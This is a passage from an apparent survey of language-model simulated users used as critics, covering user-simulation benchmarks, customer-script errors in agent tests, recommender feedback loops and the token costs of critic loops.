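SimUSER starts with a real person's history of ratings. The model summarizes the person's tastes and proposes five personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. It scores each persona $p$ by

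$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{a \in A} r_p(a) - \sum_{b \in B} r_p(b),$$

where $r_p$ is the rating the model gives when it plays that persona, $A$ contains samples from this user's history, and $B$ contains samples from other people's. The best persona is the one that most prefers what this user chose to what others chose.

The simulated user then looks through pages of items. For each item, the model first decides whether to watch or skip it and gives a reason. It then checks the decision for conflicts with the persona, such as choosing a horror film when the persona hates horror. If it finds a conflict, or too little evidence for the choice, it retrieves more memories and decides again.

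Before taking its next step, the model also generates questions about it, such as what would happen if it left the site now. It estimates the effects on the user's satisfaction and tiredness, rates how well they support the step, and revises its decision if the support is weak. Bougie and Watanabe added this check because simulated users often left too early.

Both checks are close to intrinsic self-correction, although the memories contain real past ratings. They can make a simulated user more consistent, but people are not always consistent. Someone who hates horror may still watch a horror film with friends, and a critic that compares choices with a persona would mark that choice as an error.

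In one test, 1,000 simulated users each saw 20 items and had to pick the ones their human counterparts had interacted with. When the items were films and half were real choices, SimUSER reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for Agent4Rec, an earlier simulated user. The results for harder mixes are difficult to use because the reported figures conflict. When only 2 of the 20 films were real choices, the reported precision of 84% and recall of 35% imply an accuracy of about 93%, but the paper reports 68%.

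SimUSER also predicted film ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, more accurately than Agent4Rec. Its typical error (root mean square error) was 0.50, compared with 0.76 for Agent4Rec. Removing the persona raised SimUSER's error to 0.58, and removing a memory that links users with related items raised it to 0.63. The researchers did not test a version without the self-questioning, so its contribution is unknown.

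### Training on the choices people made

A later system from the same group suggests that the contribution may be small. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *AlignUSER*, brought the true answer back, but only during training. They trained Qwen3-8B in two ways. The model learned to predict which page follows from a given page and action, so that it would know what clicking or searching does. It also learned from comparisons with recorded human behavior:

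1. The system takes a page from a real session and the action the person took there.
2. The model proposes other actions that it considers plausible for that person.
3. The system carries out each alternative in a simulated site and records the resulting page.
4. The model compares the results and explains why the person's choice was better and fitted the persona.
5. Training teaches the model to produce this explanation, followed by the person's action.

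Once trained, the simulated user works without the recorded choices. An extended version, AlignUSER+, adds SimUSER's memory of related items and, like SimUSER, questions tentative actions. The researchers tested both versions on OPeRA, a collection of real online shopping sessions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's next action exactly, including the product clicked or the text typed.

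| Alternatives compared with each human action | AlignUSER, correct next action (%) | AlignUSER+, correct next action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 53.3 |

Three comparisons per action added about 14 points. The memory and self-questioning together added less than 2.5 points in every row, so the self-questioning can't have raised this score much unless the memory lowered it.

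The 14-point gain combines the benefit of seeing human choices with the benefit of explaining them. Without comparisons, the model learned only how pages follow from actions and never practised choosing what the person chose. Zeng and colleagues separated these effects when they trained customer service agents on critiques, and found that explanations helped beyond the corrected actions. Bougie and colleagues did not run that test.

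The explanations also rest on the prompt's doubtful premise that the human choice was better. Shoppers misclick, give up and buy things on impulse. A simulated user should copy such choices, but a model that has learned to justify every choice may copy the action while learning a wrong reason for it.

Even with training, the model got nearly half of the individual actions wrong, but its sessions looked realistic overall. It visited 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for people and 4.6 for SimUSER. Its purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate, while SimUSER's was 9.9 points away. Such a simulation could help a shop estimate how many customers will buy, even if it can't predict what any one customer will do.

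### When the customer breaks the script

When a model plays a customer in an agent benchmark, the usual worry is that it will stray from the script, which contains the customer's goal and the facts. This can make a good agent fail or help a bad one pass.

Barres and Dong measured how often the simulated customer made errors in τ²-Bench. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and two people reviewed each conversation for these errors.

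| Domain | Conversations reviewed | Any customer error | Error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At the airline rate, even a perfect agent could complete only about 87% of the tasks. When leading agents pass around 80%, the simulated customer may be causing some of the remaining failures. However, the tasks have improved since this audit, and a newer model playing the customer may follow the script better.

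The telecom customer made fewer errors because the environment limited what it could get wrong. The customer has a simulated phone whose settings it can read and change. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks the phone instead of making up an answer. The airline and retail customers have only a written description. External feedback therefore seems to help a simulated user for the same reason it helps an agent.

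More precise scripts are another way to limit errors. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the source of Sierra's harder knowledge-base tasks, uses conditional rules for some of the customer's moves. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket. The model playing the customer improvises the rest of the conversation. After the experiments, the researchers checked all the trajectories for unintended shortcuts.

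### A critic for every message

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) found in *From Conversation to Query Execution* that small changes in a user's wording can decide whether an agent succeeds. They used EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which agents use hospital records to answer questions from a simulated user, who starts with a vague question and gradually reveals the details.

One user might ask about patients with diabetes and then say, "How many of those are over 65?" Another might word the age question slightly differently, and the agent may drop the diabetes condition and count all patients over 65. On the simpler type of task, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded at least once in five tries on 97% of tasks, but in all five tries on only 58%. The agent's random sampling was turned off, so the difference came mainly from variation in the user's messages.

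Lee and colleagues wanted that variation without outright mistakes, so they added a critic. Before each message goes out, a verifier compares it with the script and a list of rules, such as not revealing every goal at once. If the message fails, another call to the model explains the problem and rewrites the message, and the verifier checks it again. Neither the simulated user nor the critic can see the database or the correct answer, since a hint from the user would spoil the test.

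A validator reads the whole conversation after it ends. If the simulated user broke a rule, the system discards the conversation and starts again, even if the agent succeeded. The system also passes the validator's explanation to the verifier and the rewriting step, much as Reflexion passes a lesson to the next attempt.

Some mistakes still got through. The simulated user left out a condition in 42% of the errors that led to a restart, ended the conversation too early in 20%, and departed from its instructions in 16%. Most of the rest were breaches of style, such as sounding like an AI assistant. Correcting one type of error could also introduce another. For example, a rewrite that adds a forgotten condition might reveal too many goals at once. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of following many rules at once, and expect stronger models to do better. They did not report how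 often rewrites introduced new errors.

Unlike the verifier, the validator sees the correct database query. This helps it spot missing details but can also cause it to reject a natural question for leaving out information the user had no way to know, such as the particular diagnosis codes the query needs for "hypertension". RAH's critic avoids this problem because it compares a prediction only with the reaction that prediction was meant to match.

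In a manual check of 100 conversations, the validator wrongly rejected 10% and wrongly accepted 9%. None of the errors it missed was serious enough to invalidate a task. This rate is well below those in the τ²-Bench audit, but it describes what remained after much filtering. Wrong rejections don't count against the agent, since the conversation starts again, but they may remove some of the natural phrasing that real users would produce.

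### Keeping a list of unfinished goals

When a simulated customer forgets its goals, a better record of them may help more than a critic. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores the customer's goals outside the conversation in a stack, a list with the newest entry first. Before each message, the model can add an entry, remove the top one, change one, or leave the stack as it is. It then writes the message with the current stack in its prompt.

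In the ticket case, the stack would begin with the goal of cancelling the flight. When the agent asks for the booking number, the model adds that request on top, answers it and removes it, which brings the cancellation back to the top. If the agent refuses, the model changes the goal to the one the script gives for a refusal.

The paper compared ARGUS with a plain simulated customer and two self-checking methods. "Verify" checks each message before sending it, and "Reflection" also rewrites messages that fail. A judge model scored whether the conversations were faithful to the facts, followed the rules, completed the goals and used the correct format. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one weak area lowers it sharply. The table gives averages over six models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. MultiWOZ covers bookings such as hotels and trains.

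| Average script score (%) | Retail | Airline | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated customer | 67.3 | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| Verify | 68.7 | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| Reflection | 64.5 | 68.6 | 80.8 |
| ARGUS | 84.0 | 79.3 | 83.2 |

On the retail tasks, Reflection scored below the plain customer with all six models. It also raised the rate of invented information from 16% to 22%. This fits what Lee and colleagues saw in the hospital benchmark, where a rewrite could introduce a new error. Checking alone made little difference either way.

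The stack helped far more on retail and airline tasks than on MultiWOZ, where it made little difference and the plain customer already did well. ARGUS does not check the stack itself, so if the model removes a goal too early, the error carries into later messages.

Zheng and colleagues used a critic for training instead. GPT-5.1 scored each stack update and message, and a small model learned only from a stronger model's steps that had perfect scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small model's own steps using the same critic's scores. With Qwen3-8B, the retail score rose from 72.5% to 85.8%, and the airline score from 69.0% to 80.7%, even though the training included no airline tasks. Copying a stronger model probably explains much of the improvement, since the reinforcement stage added 2.5 to 4.8 points across the three sets of tasks.

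The choice of simulated customer had a large effect on the agent's results. With the same model as the agent throughout, the average success rate on retail tasks was 46% with the plain customers and 58% with ARGUS, while on airline tasks it fell from 42% to 40%. The 12-point retail difference is larger than most gains from adding a critic to an agent, so a comparison between agents means little unless they face the same simulated customer.

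Some of the agent's successes were also undeserved. With the other methods, simulated customers broke the script in between 48% and 61% of successful retail conversations, compared with 34% for ARGUS. For instance, they revealed important details too early or gave up a requirement when the agent struggled. An agent trained on such conversations could learn to rely on customers who give in.

### Simulated customers and real people

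A simulated customer that always follows its script may still behave very differently from a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by having 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and running 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent. Three separate groups of people each covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

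They compared simulated and human customers on communication style, how they gave information, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to the agent's errors. Each of these combines several measures, such as how often messages are polite. For a measure with the value $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

If people were polite in 20% of messages and a model in 60%, the model would score 50. The researchers also compared how the customers rated the service, and how often the agent succeeded with each kind of customer on tasks of similar difficulty. The overall score is the average of all six parts.

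| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Gap in agent's success (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
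| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score but was still well below the human level. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to supply all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were models trained specifically to imitate people.

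A simulated customer can be realistic in one respect and not in another. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but the agent's success rate with GPT-4o was closer to its rate with people. That difference was 9.6 points, only slightly larger than the difference between groups of people. GPT-4o might therefore be the better simulated customer for a developer who only wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed, despite its lower overall score.

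Simulated users were worse at judging the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. Simulated satisfaction is therefore a poor signal for a critic to pass on to an agent. τ-bench's pass or fail score would not work as a substitute either, because it had little connection with how people rated the conversation.

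The human customers were paid participants acting out a script, so none of them had a real family emergency or stood to lose $128. Real customers may be more upset or less clear about what they want, in which case the comparison understates the gap. The behavior scores also compare averages, so a model could match the average without reproducing the variation among people.

Enforcing the script closes only part of the gap between simulated users and real people. ARGUS and the hospital benchmark both penalize customers who reveal too much too soon, which is one way simulated users differ from people. But a critic that checks the script can still give full marks to a perfectly patient customer who answers every question. In the hospital benchmark, the most common error was leaving out a condition, which real users surely do too. The benchmark has to forbid this because the agent could not otherwise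 find the one answer that counts as correct.

Adding a personality to the script does not reliably solve the problem. τ²-Bench gives some of its simulated telecom customers the persona of a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone, and others that of a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by it. Agents did better with the administrator, as expected, but with customers who had no personality description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

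## Simulated users as critics of recommender systems

A simulated user is useful if its objections lead to better recommendations, even if it doesn't behave exactly like a person. In the basic loop, a recommender proposes an item, and the simulated user either accepts it or explains what is wrong with it. If it objects, the recommender tries again with the objection in its prompt. This critic corrects the recommendations themselves, rather than a description of the user's taste as RAH's critic did.

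InteRecAgent, an early recommender described in *Recommender AI Agent* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2023), has both a critic and a simulated user but keeps the two separate. GPT-4 talks to the user and calls ordinary recommendation models as tools. It plans all the tool calls at once, and the system runs them. A second language model then judges the plan, the results and the draft reply. If it finds a fault, such as a missing step, the agent plans again using the critique. This critic checks whether the agent used its tools properly, not whether the user will like the result.

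In the test, GPT-4 played a user looking for a particular game, film or beauty product. Its prompt named the target and told it to reject anything else, giving a few details about the target each time it did so. InteRecAgent found the target within five turns in 87% of conversations about games and 54% of those about beauty products, compared with 78% and 15% for GPT-4 without the tools. The simulated user knew the target, so its objections contained hints, whereas a critic for real use has to object without knowing the target. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) lists such leaks among the known problems with simulated users, along with accepting recommendations too readily and favoring popular items.

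### Two agents and a list of artists

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation*, built a loop of this kind from two agents, both running on GPT-4o mini. The agents see a real person's history and a list of 20 items, and the task is to pick the one the person chose next. The other 19 are random items the person never chose.

Each agent also consults a trained recommendation model, which has learned from many users' behavior. For the simulated user this is always SASRec, a model that predicts a person's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. The recommender can use SASRec or a different model. The loop runs as follows:

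1. The recommender's trained model reads the history and suggests an item.
2. The recommendation agent reads the history, the suggestion and its memory of earlier rounds. It proposes an item from the list and gives a reason.
3. SASRec scores how well the proposed item fits the history.
4. The simulated user reads the history, the proposal, the reason, the score and its own memory. It decides whether this is the best item on the list and explains its decision.
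5. If the answer is yes, the loop ends. If not, the system adds the proposal, the reason and the objection to both memories, and the recommendation agent tries again.

The experiments allowed up to four rounds. If the simulated user never accepts, the loop returns the last proposal. Both agents improve only through their memories, since their weights stay fixed. The recommendation agent can also use its memory to argue for an item the simulated user has rejected.

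In one example from the music service LastFM, the recommendation agent infers a taste for upbeat and experimental sounds from the user's history and proposes the artist Charlie Clouser. The simulated user, which has been given SASRec's score, replies that it would prefer Kirsty MacColl, Rusko or Maserati. The agent switches to Rusko, and the simulated user accepts. The critic was working as a second recommender, because its objection cut the list from 20 artists to three.

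### What the loop added

Cai and colleagues tested the loop with seven recommendation models on LastFM, the game store Steam and the film ratings collection MovieLens. They report an average relative gain of 11.52% over the recommendation agent alone. The average share of correct picks rose from 34.0% to 37.3%.

The simulated user improved more, by an average of 21.12% over the same simulated user without the loop. Its task was to distinguish items a person had chosen from items they had not. On LastFM, when half the items were real choices, its F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.63, mainly because it recognized 50% of the real choices instead of 35%.

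With SASRec as the recommender's model on LastFM, the hit rate (the share of correct picks) was 0.287 for SASRec alone, 0.320 for the recommendation agent and 0.377 for the full loop. A simpler design, in which the agent proposed five artists and the simulated user picked one, scored 0.361. The LastFM test has only about 122 users, so the four rates amount to 35, 39, 46 and 44 correct picks. The full loop beat the agent by seven users and the simpler design by two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

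Converting the other published rates into counts shows where the gains came from.

| Correct picks | LastFM (about 122 users) | Steam (200) | MovieLens (about 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini choosing directly | 44 | 67 | 13 |
| SASRec choosing directly | 35 | 76 | 39 |
| Recommendation agent with SASRec | 39 | 78 | 39 |
| Agent proposes five, simulated user picks one | 44 | 79 | 38 |
| Full loop, SASRec behind both agents | 46 | 82 | 41 |
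| Loop without SASRec for the simulated user | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| Loop without SASRec for the recommender | 43 | 79 | 38 |
| Loop without SASRec for either | 42 | 65 | 20 |

Over the three datasets, the full loop made 169 correct picks, the simpler design 161 and the agent alone 156. So the back-and-forth seems to add only a little beyond a second opinion.

Without any trained model, the loop made 127 correct picks, barely more than the 124 from asking GPT-4o mini once. It did worse on LastFM and Steam and better on MovieLens. The loop therefore helps mostly by combining the language model's general knowledge with SASRec's knowledge of user behavior. On LastFM, GPT-4o mini did better by itself than as an agent given SASRec's suggestion, so part of the loop's gain there may come from correcting for a bad suggestion.

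Gains shrank with more rounds. By the fourth, the LastFM hit rate was improving little, and the simulated user's precision had fallen slightly since the third.

Cai and colleagues also checked for position and popularity bias. When they always put the right artist first or last in the list, the agent usually did no better than with a random order, so it was not just picking by position. The loop recommended less popular artists more often from the second round on. This may partly reflect the test itself, since most artists on a random list are fairly obscure and an agent that gives up a popular first choice will usually choose a less popular one next.

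### When both agents trust the same model

Both agents use SASRec, so the critic is less independent than it looks. If the recommendation agent forwards SASRec's suggestion, SASRec then scores its own choice. A wrong suggestion may get a high score, which encourages the simulated user to accept it and end the loop. The agents also share a language model, and Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers from similar models.

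The overlap caused little measurable harm in these tests, but the score also helped very little. Without SASRec, the simulated user made only four fewer correct picks out of 169.

Results with other recommendation models suggest that the critic helps most when it has information the recommender lacks. On LastFM, the weakest model, MoRec, made 20 correct picks alone, 26 as part of an agent and 38 when that agent was in the loop. SASRec made 35 by itself, so much of that gain may come from SASRec's information reaching a weaker recommender through the simulated user's objections. The gains were smaller for the strongest model, LLaRA, which was already well ahead of SASRec. The loop raised its agent's count from 54 to 59 on LastFM, from 93 to 95 on Steam and from 46 to 47 on MovieLens.

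Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Interaction For Conversation Recommendation via Generative Reward Model Based Simulated User*, trained the simulated user itself. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on conversations in which people asked for films. The model learned to predict whether the user would accept a film and to criticize a list of films by genre, actors, writers and directors, both without knowing the target film.

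The recommender, an untrained language model, starts with 16 lists of ten films. The system keeps the four lists with the highest predicted acceptance, and the simulated user writes four critiques of each. The recommender turns these critiques into 16 new lists, and the cycle repeats up to a depth of five. Finally, the system uses the simulated user's scores to rank every film that appeared in any list and recommends the top ones.

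With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the recommender, this raised the share of right films in the top ten from 14.5% to 35.2% on INSPIRED, a small set of film conversations. When an untrained model gave the scores, the figure fell to 15.6%, about the same as recommending the most popular films to everyone (15.5%). Using an untrained model for the critiques lowered it only to 30.0%, so in this loop, knowing which films people accept mattered more than explaining what was wrong with the others.

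The trained simulated user also did much of the recommending. GPT-4o was the best of four recommenders without it, at 21.7%, but the worst with it, at 31.7%. The other three, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored between 32.4% and 35.2% with it. When the critic has learned people's preferences and makes the final ranking, the recommender mainly has to supply plausible candidates.

### Criticism that changes the recommender's lists through training

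These loops have to run the simulated user for every recommendation. An alternative is to use its criticism only while training the recommender.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common problem in reinforcement learning, that a low reward doesn't show what was wrong. Suppose a reader likes fantasy novels. One recommender suggests books on finance, and another suggests fantasy novels the reader has already read. Both get the same low reward, but they need opposite corrections.

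VerRec trains a language model to read a customer's purchase history and write the product code of the next item to recommend. For each product the model proposes, a larger language model plays the customer and writes a rating and a review, based on the customer's earlier ratings and reviews and on other people's reviews of the product. The recommender reads the new review and then either proposes a different product or repeats its first choice.

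For example, one customer had read *The Hobbit*, two Harry Potter books and other fantasy adventures. The recommender proposed *Twilight*. The simulated customer gave it two stars out of five and asked for less romance and more adventure, and the recommender then proposed *The Lightning Thief* instead.

The simulated rating is not the reward. Training compares both the original and the revised proposals with the product that the customer really bought next. A correct proposal earns 1. A wrong proposal $y$ earns

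$$r(y) = -\,\frac{1/\log(\rho(y)+1)}{\sum_{y'} 1/\log(\rho(y')+1)},$$

where $\rho(y)$ is its rank in the model's own order of preference and the sum covers all the wrong proposals in the group. The model therefore loses most for the mistakes it was most confident about. Training also treats each revised proposal as if the model had made it from the history alone, much as ReflectPO removes its hints. After training, the recommender works without the simulated customer.

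The researchers tested VerRec on Amazon purchases, ranking each shop category's whole catalog of roughly 7,000 to 14,000 products.

| Next purchase among the top ten (%) | Phones | Baby products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.62 | 2.34 | 5.67 |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards only | 4.77 | 2.47 | 5.87 |
| VerRec | 5.25 | 2.79 | 6.23 |

These are averages of five runs. The gains over rewards alone are 6% to 13% in relative terms, but at most half a percentage point in absolute terms.

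Further tests on the phone data show that the content of the reviews mattered. A version that trained on just as many proposals but without reviews did worse than VerRec, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. Replacing the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it" was little better than giving no feedback. The recommender did worse with a review of the same product written for a different customer than with no review. The earlier experiments with RAH and the two-agent loop lacked this kind of control. The test used records of what people had bought, not live customers.

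### Criticism that changes the rules for the whole list

A list of recommendations can be poor even when every item suits the user, for example if it shows the same product five times. Large shops use rules to prevent this after the recommender has ranked the items, and engineers have to keep the rules up to date. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) automated much of this work at Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform.

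A language model reviews a displayed list from a particular user's point of view, given what the user has recently viewed and seems to want. It flags lists that seem repetitive or tiring, rather than predicting clicks, and names the products involved. In one case, it found three nearly identical handheld massagers that the rules had missed because the catalog filed them under different categories. In another, it found similar trousers at positions 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which the rule against repetition had missed because it compared only neighboring products.

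A second agent groups similar complaints and works out why the rules failed. The system can then adjust a similarity threshold, change the penalty for repetition, limit how often a kind of product appears, or correct the catalog's categories. Each change has fixed bounds, and the agents cannot write new code or alter the ranking model. A proposed change must pass four checks before full deployment:

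1. The system applies it to the lists that prompted the complaint.
2. The system replays past traffic to look for side effects.
3. The staff responsible for the rules review it.
4. A controlled test compares it with the old rules on live traffic.

If a change does damage in the live test, the system reverses it.

For one month, Kuaishou used rules maintained by SR-Agent for the lists shown to 2.5% of its traffic, while the comparison group kept the manually configured rules. Orders rose by 0.71%, browsing depth by 0.34% and the number of product categories people clicked on in a week by 0.48%. These changes are small and reported without margins of error, but they were measured on real customers. Some of the gain could come from updating the rules more often, regardless of who found the faults, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated user.

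In a check of the complaints themselves, people working without the model flagged 36 of 500 lists as bad. The model flagged 142, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of those. The people working without the model may have missed about a hundred bad lists, or reviewers who read a detailed complaint may be more willing to call a list bad than people who see only the list. The live test is better evidence because customers never saw the complaints.

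### Criticism that changes what the agent remembers

*EvoRec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated user's opinion with real clicks and purchases. It recommends advertisements for local services, also on Kuaishou. One agent infers what the user needs. Another chooses the search tools and decides how to divide the search between those needs and the user's past interests. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

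When a user responds to an advertisement, a reflection agent compares the response with the record of how EvoRec made its recommendations. If EvoRec failed to recommend the service, the agent looks for the decision responsible. EvoRec may have missed a need or made a bad plan. To test whether an earlier lesson was at fault, the system repeats the decision without that lesson and checks whether the error disappears.

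The reflection agent then writes a repair note for that user. In one case, the records showed that a user was budget-conscious and had viewed a deposit-free offer, but EvoRec had not inferred any need from this. The user later signed up for a deposit-free phone rental. The repair note linked the user's budget to a need for low upfront costs. When EvoRec ran the recommendation again with the note, the rental appeared near the top.

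The note could not name the rental, because notes may change only how the agents infer needs and plan searches. If it had named the rental, the replay would have tested little more than whether the agent could copy an answer. Notes that pass the replay can also contribute to general lessons for other users. If a note later causes an error, EvoRec withdraws it.

To test whether the notes helped with new recommendations, the researchers let the notes build up for a week and then predicted the next day's conversions, such as sign-ups or purchases. The share of users for whom EvoRec placed a correct item in its top 50 rose from 23.90% to 24.48%. Among the 18.5% of users who had notes, it rose from 24.25% to 27.42%.

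Withdrawing bad notes became more important over time. With withdrawal, the overall relative gain grew from 2.4% on the first test day to 2.9% three days later. In a version that could not detect errors caused by its own notes, the gain shrank to 1.5%. This is a measured example of the problem Xiong and colleagues described, in which stored mistakes spoil later work.

In a seven-day live test, advertising revenue was 4.6% higher with EvoRec than with the existing system, and the advertisement conversion rate was 3.5% higher. The test evaluated EvoRec as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the notes contributed. Revenue here is the amount Kuaishou billed its advertisers, which doesn't directly measure whether users were happier with what they saw.

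### Criticism that changes the recommender's code

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-EvolveRec*, gave simulated users influence over the recommender's design. Their system starts with a working recommender and repeats these steps:

1. It trains the recommender and measures its accuracy on recorded choices set aside for this purpose.
2. Simulated users with different histories and habits criticize the recommendations, and a language model summarizes their complaints.
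3. A diagnosis program examines the recommender's internals. For instance, it checks whether the recommender represents different products so similarly that it can't tell them apart.
4. A language model searches research papers for remedies, plans a change and rewrites the code.
5. It also updates the diagnosis program to examine the new code and measure what the simulated users complained about.

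If the simulated users find the lists repetitive, the last step might add a metric for variety, which can be used in the next rewrite to check whether the complaint was justified. Some complaints are unjustified. For example, the simulated users sometimes objected to several albums by the same artist, which a fan may want.

In the final test, the recommender ranked the item a person actually chose next along with 99 random ones. The table shows NDCG@5 for runs that started from SASRec.

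| Information that guided the rewriting | CDs | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.356 | 0.233 |
| Accuracy score only | 0.361 | 0.251 |
| Score and diagnosis program | 0.368 | 0.252 |
| Score and simulated users | 0.375 | 0.257 |
| Score, simulated users and diagnosis program | 0.379 | 0.258 |
| The same, with an updated diagnosis program | 0.387 | 0.260 |

Simulated users helped more than the diagnosis program did, although the differences on electronics are small. They were not especially good at predicting people's choices, identifying the real choice among 20 items 35% of the time for CDs and 22% for electronics. However, a critic can be wrong about most individual choices and still notice a common fault, such as a list of expensive electronics for people who buy cheap accessories. Summarizing many users' complaints also helps filter out individual errors.

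Kim and colleagues then measured satisfaction with two other groups of simulated users, which had different personas or software and represented people whose data had not guided the rewriting. On the CD data, satisfaction with the rewritten SASRec rose from 4.6 out of 10 to 5.0 in one group and 4.9 in the other, so the improvement was not limited to one particular simulation. But all these critics were language models and may share the same preferences. No real users took part, and the researchers leave a live test to future work.

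### Simulated critics and real choices

A gain is circular if the same simulated user both guides the recommender and scores it. Most of the offline gains here avoid this, because the final score compares recommendations with people's recorded choices. VerRec's test with the wrong customer's reviews shows that bad simulated criticism can lower such a score. When the score rises, the criticism has probably helped the recommender predict recorded behavior. A higher satisfaction score from another simulated user is much weaker evidence.

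Recorded choices still can't show whether people would prefer the new recommendations. A customer might have been just as happy with several other products, but the test counts all of those as mistakes. Earlier recommenders also influenced what customers saw and bought, so a new recommender can score well partly by imitating them. Choosing from a short list, such as one artist out of 20, is also much easier than searching a full catalog, where even VerRec put the right product in its top ten only about 3% to 6% of the time.

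The circularity becomes more serious when recommenders train on simulated choices. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) studies this with RecLoop, in which simulated users choose from what the recommender shows them, and the recommender then retrains on their choices. *EchoTrace* (2026) similarly mixes a controlled share of a language model's recommendations with real records in later training data. If the simulated users favor popular items, each retrained recommender may show more of them, leading the users to choose popular items even more often in the next cycle. Cai and colleagues' popularity test could not detect this because their loop never retrained a recommender on the simulated user's decisions.

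Faults in the language model can enter the same cycle. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which presents a simulator for evaluating recommenders, warns that the model's biases and unfounded assumptions can carry through into simulated behavior. It also reports that the model sometimes invented details when judging rare or newly added items. Shops have the most reason to simulate reactions to these items because they have the fewest real ones, but this also leaves them little data to check the simulation against.

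*Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025) acknowledges that simulated users differ from real ones but still uses one for testing. This simulated user knows the target item, as InteRecAgent's did. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender agents, lists the calibration of simulated users as an unsolved problem in evaluation.

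The two live tests at Kuaishou avoid this problem but don't show how much the critic contributed. SR-Agent changed how the company maintained its rules as well as who criticized the lists, and EvoRec learned from real feedback. A more direct test would give some customers recommendations from the system with its simulated critic and others recommendations from the same system without the critic. A third group could receive recommendations based on criticism written for somebody else, to test whether the critic's feedback reflects the individual customer's preferences.

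## What critic loops cost and where to spend them

Every critic loop has running costs, partly because it makes extra model calls. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls instead of one, because each round adds a critique and a rewrite. Providers also charge for the text each call has to read, which includes the task, the draft and usually the history.

The calls also take time. Each rewrite has to wait for its critique, so the seven calls run one after another, whereas seven independent attempts could run at once. The loop may also use up actions in the environment. In Vasudev and colleagues' tests, repeated objections exhausted an agent's step limit.

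Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured token use in ChatDev, a system in which language models play the members of a software team. Exchanges between programmer and reviewer used an average of 59.4% of all tokens over 30 tasks. Some loops cost much less because they stop early. *ATLAS* (2026), which compares ways of allocating computation to a question, found that the critic in Self-Refine accepted the first draft on most questions. For those questions, the loop added only one call and left the draft unchanged.

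### Why later rounds cost more

An agent normally sends its whole history to the model with every call. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, results and criticism. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn and 11,000 on the tenth, for a total of 65,000 over the ten turns. Doubling the number of turns to twenty raises the total to 230,000, about 3.5 times as much. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports that one agent's token use grew this way to about a million per software issue.

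Caching makes the rereading cheaper. The provider keeps its work on text it has already processed and charges less when the same text comes again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that output costs the most per token, fresh input less, and cached input the least. *TurnCost* (2026) writes the cost of a run with $T$ turns as

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[p_{\text{cache}}\,h_t + p_{\text{in}}\,(C_t-h_t) + p_{\text{out}}\,o_t\big],$$

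where $C_t$ is the number of tokens sent on turn $t$, $h_t$ is the part that comes from the cache, $o_t$ is the number of tokens the model writes, and each $p$ is a price. If cached text costs a tenth as much as fresh text, the reading in the example costs as much as 16,400 fresh tokens over ten turns and 41,900 over twenty. Doubling the turns still multiplies the cost of reading by about 2.6. Caching also lowers only the price, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, and the model processes just as many tokens.

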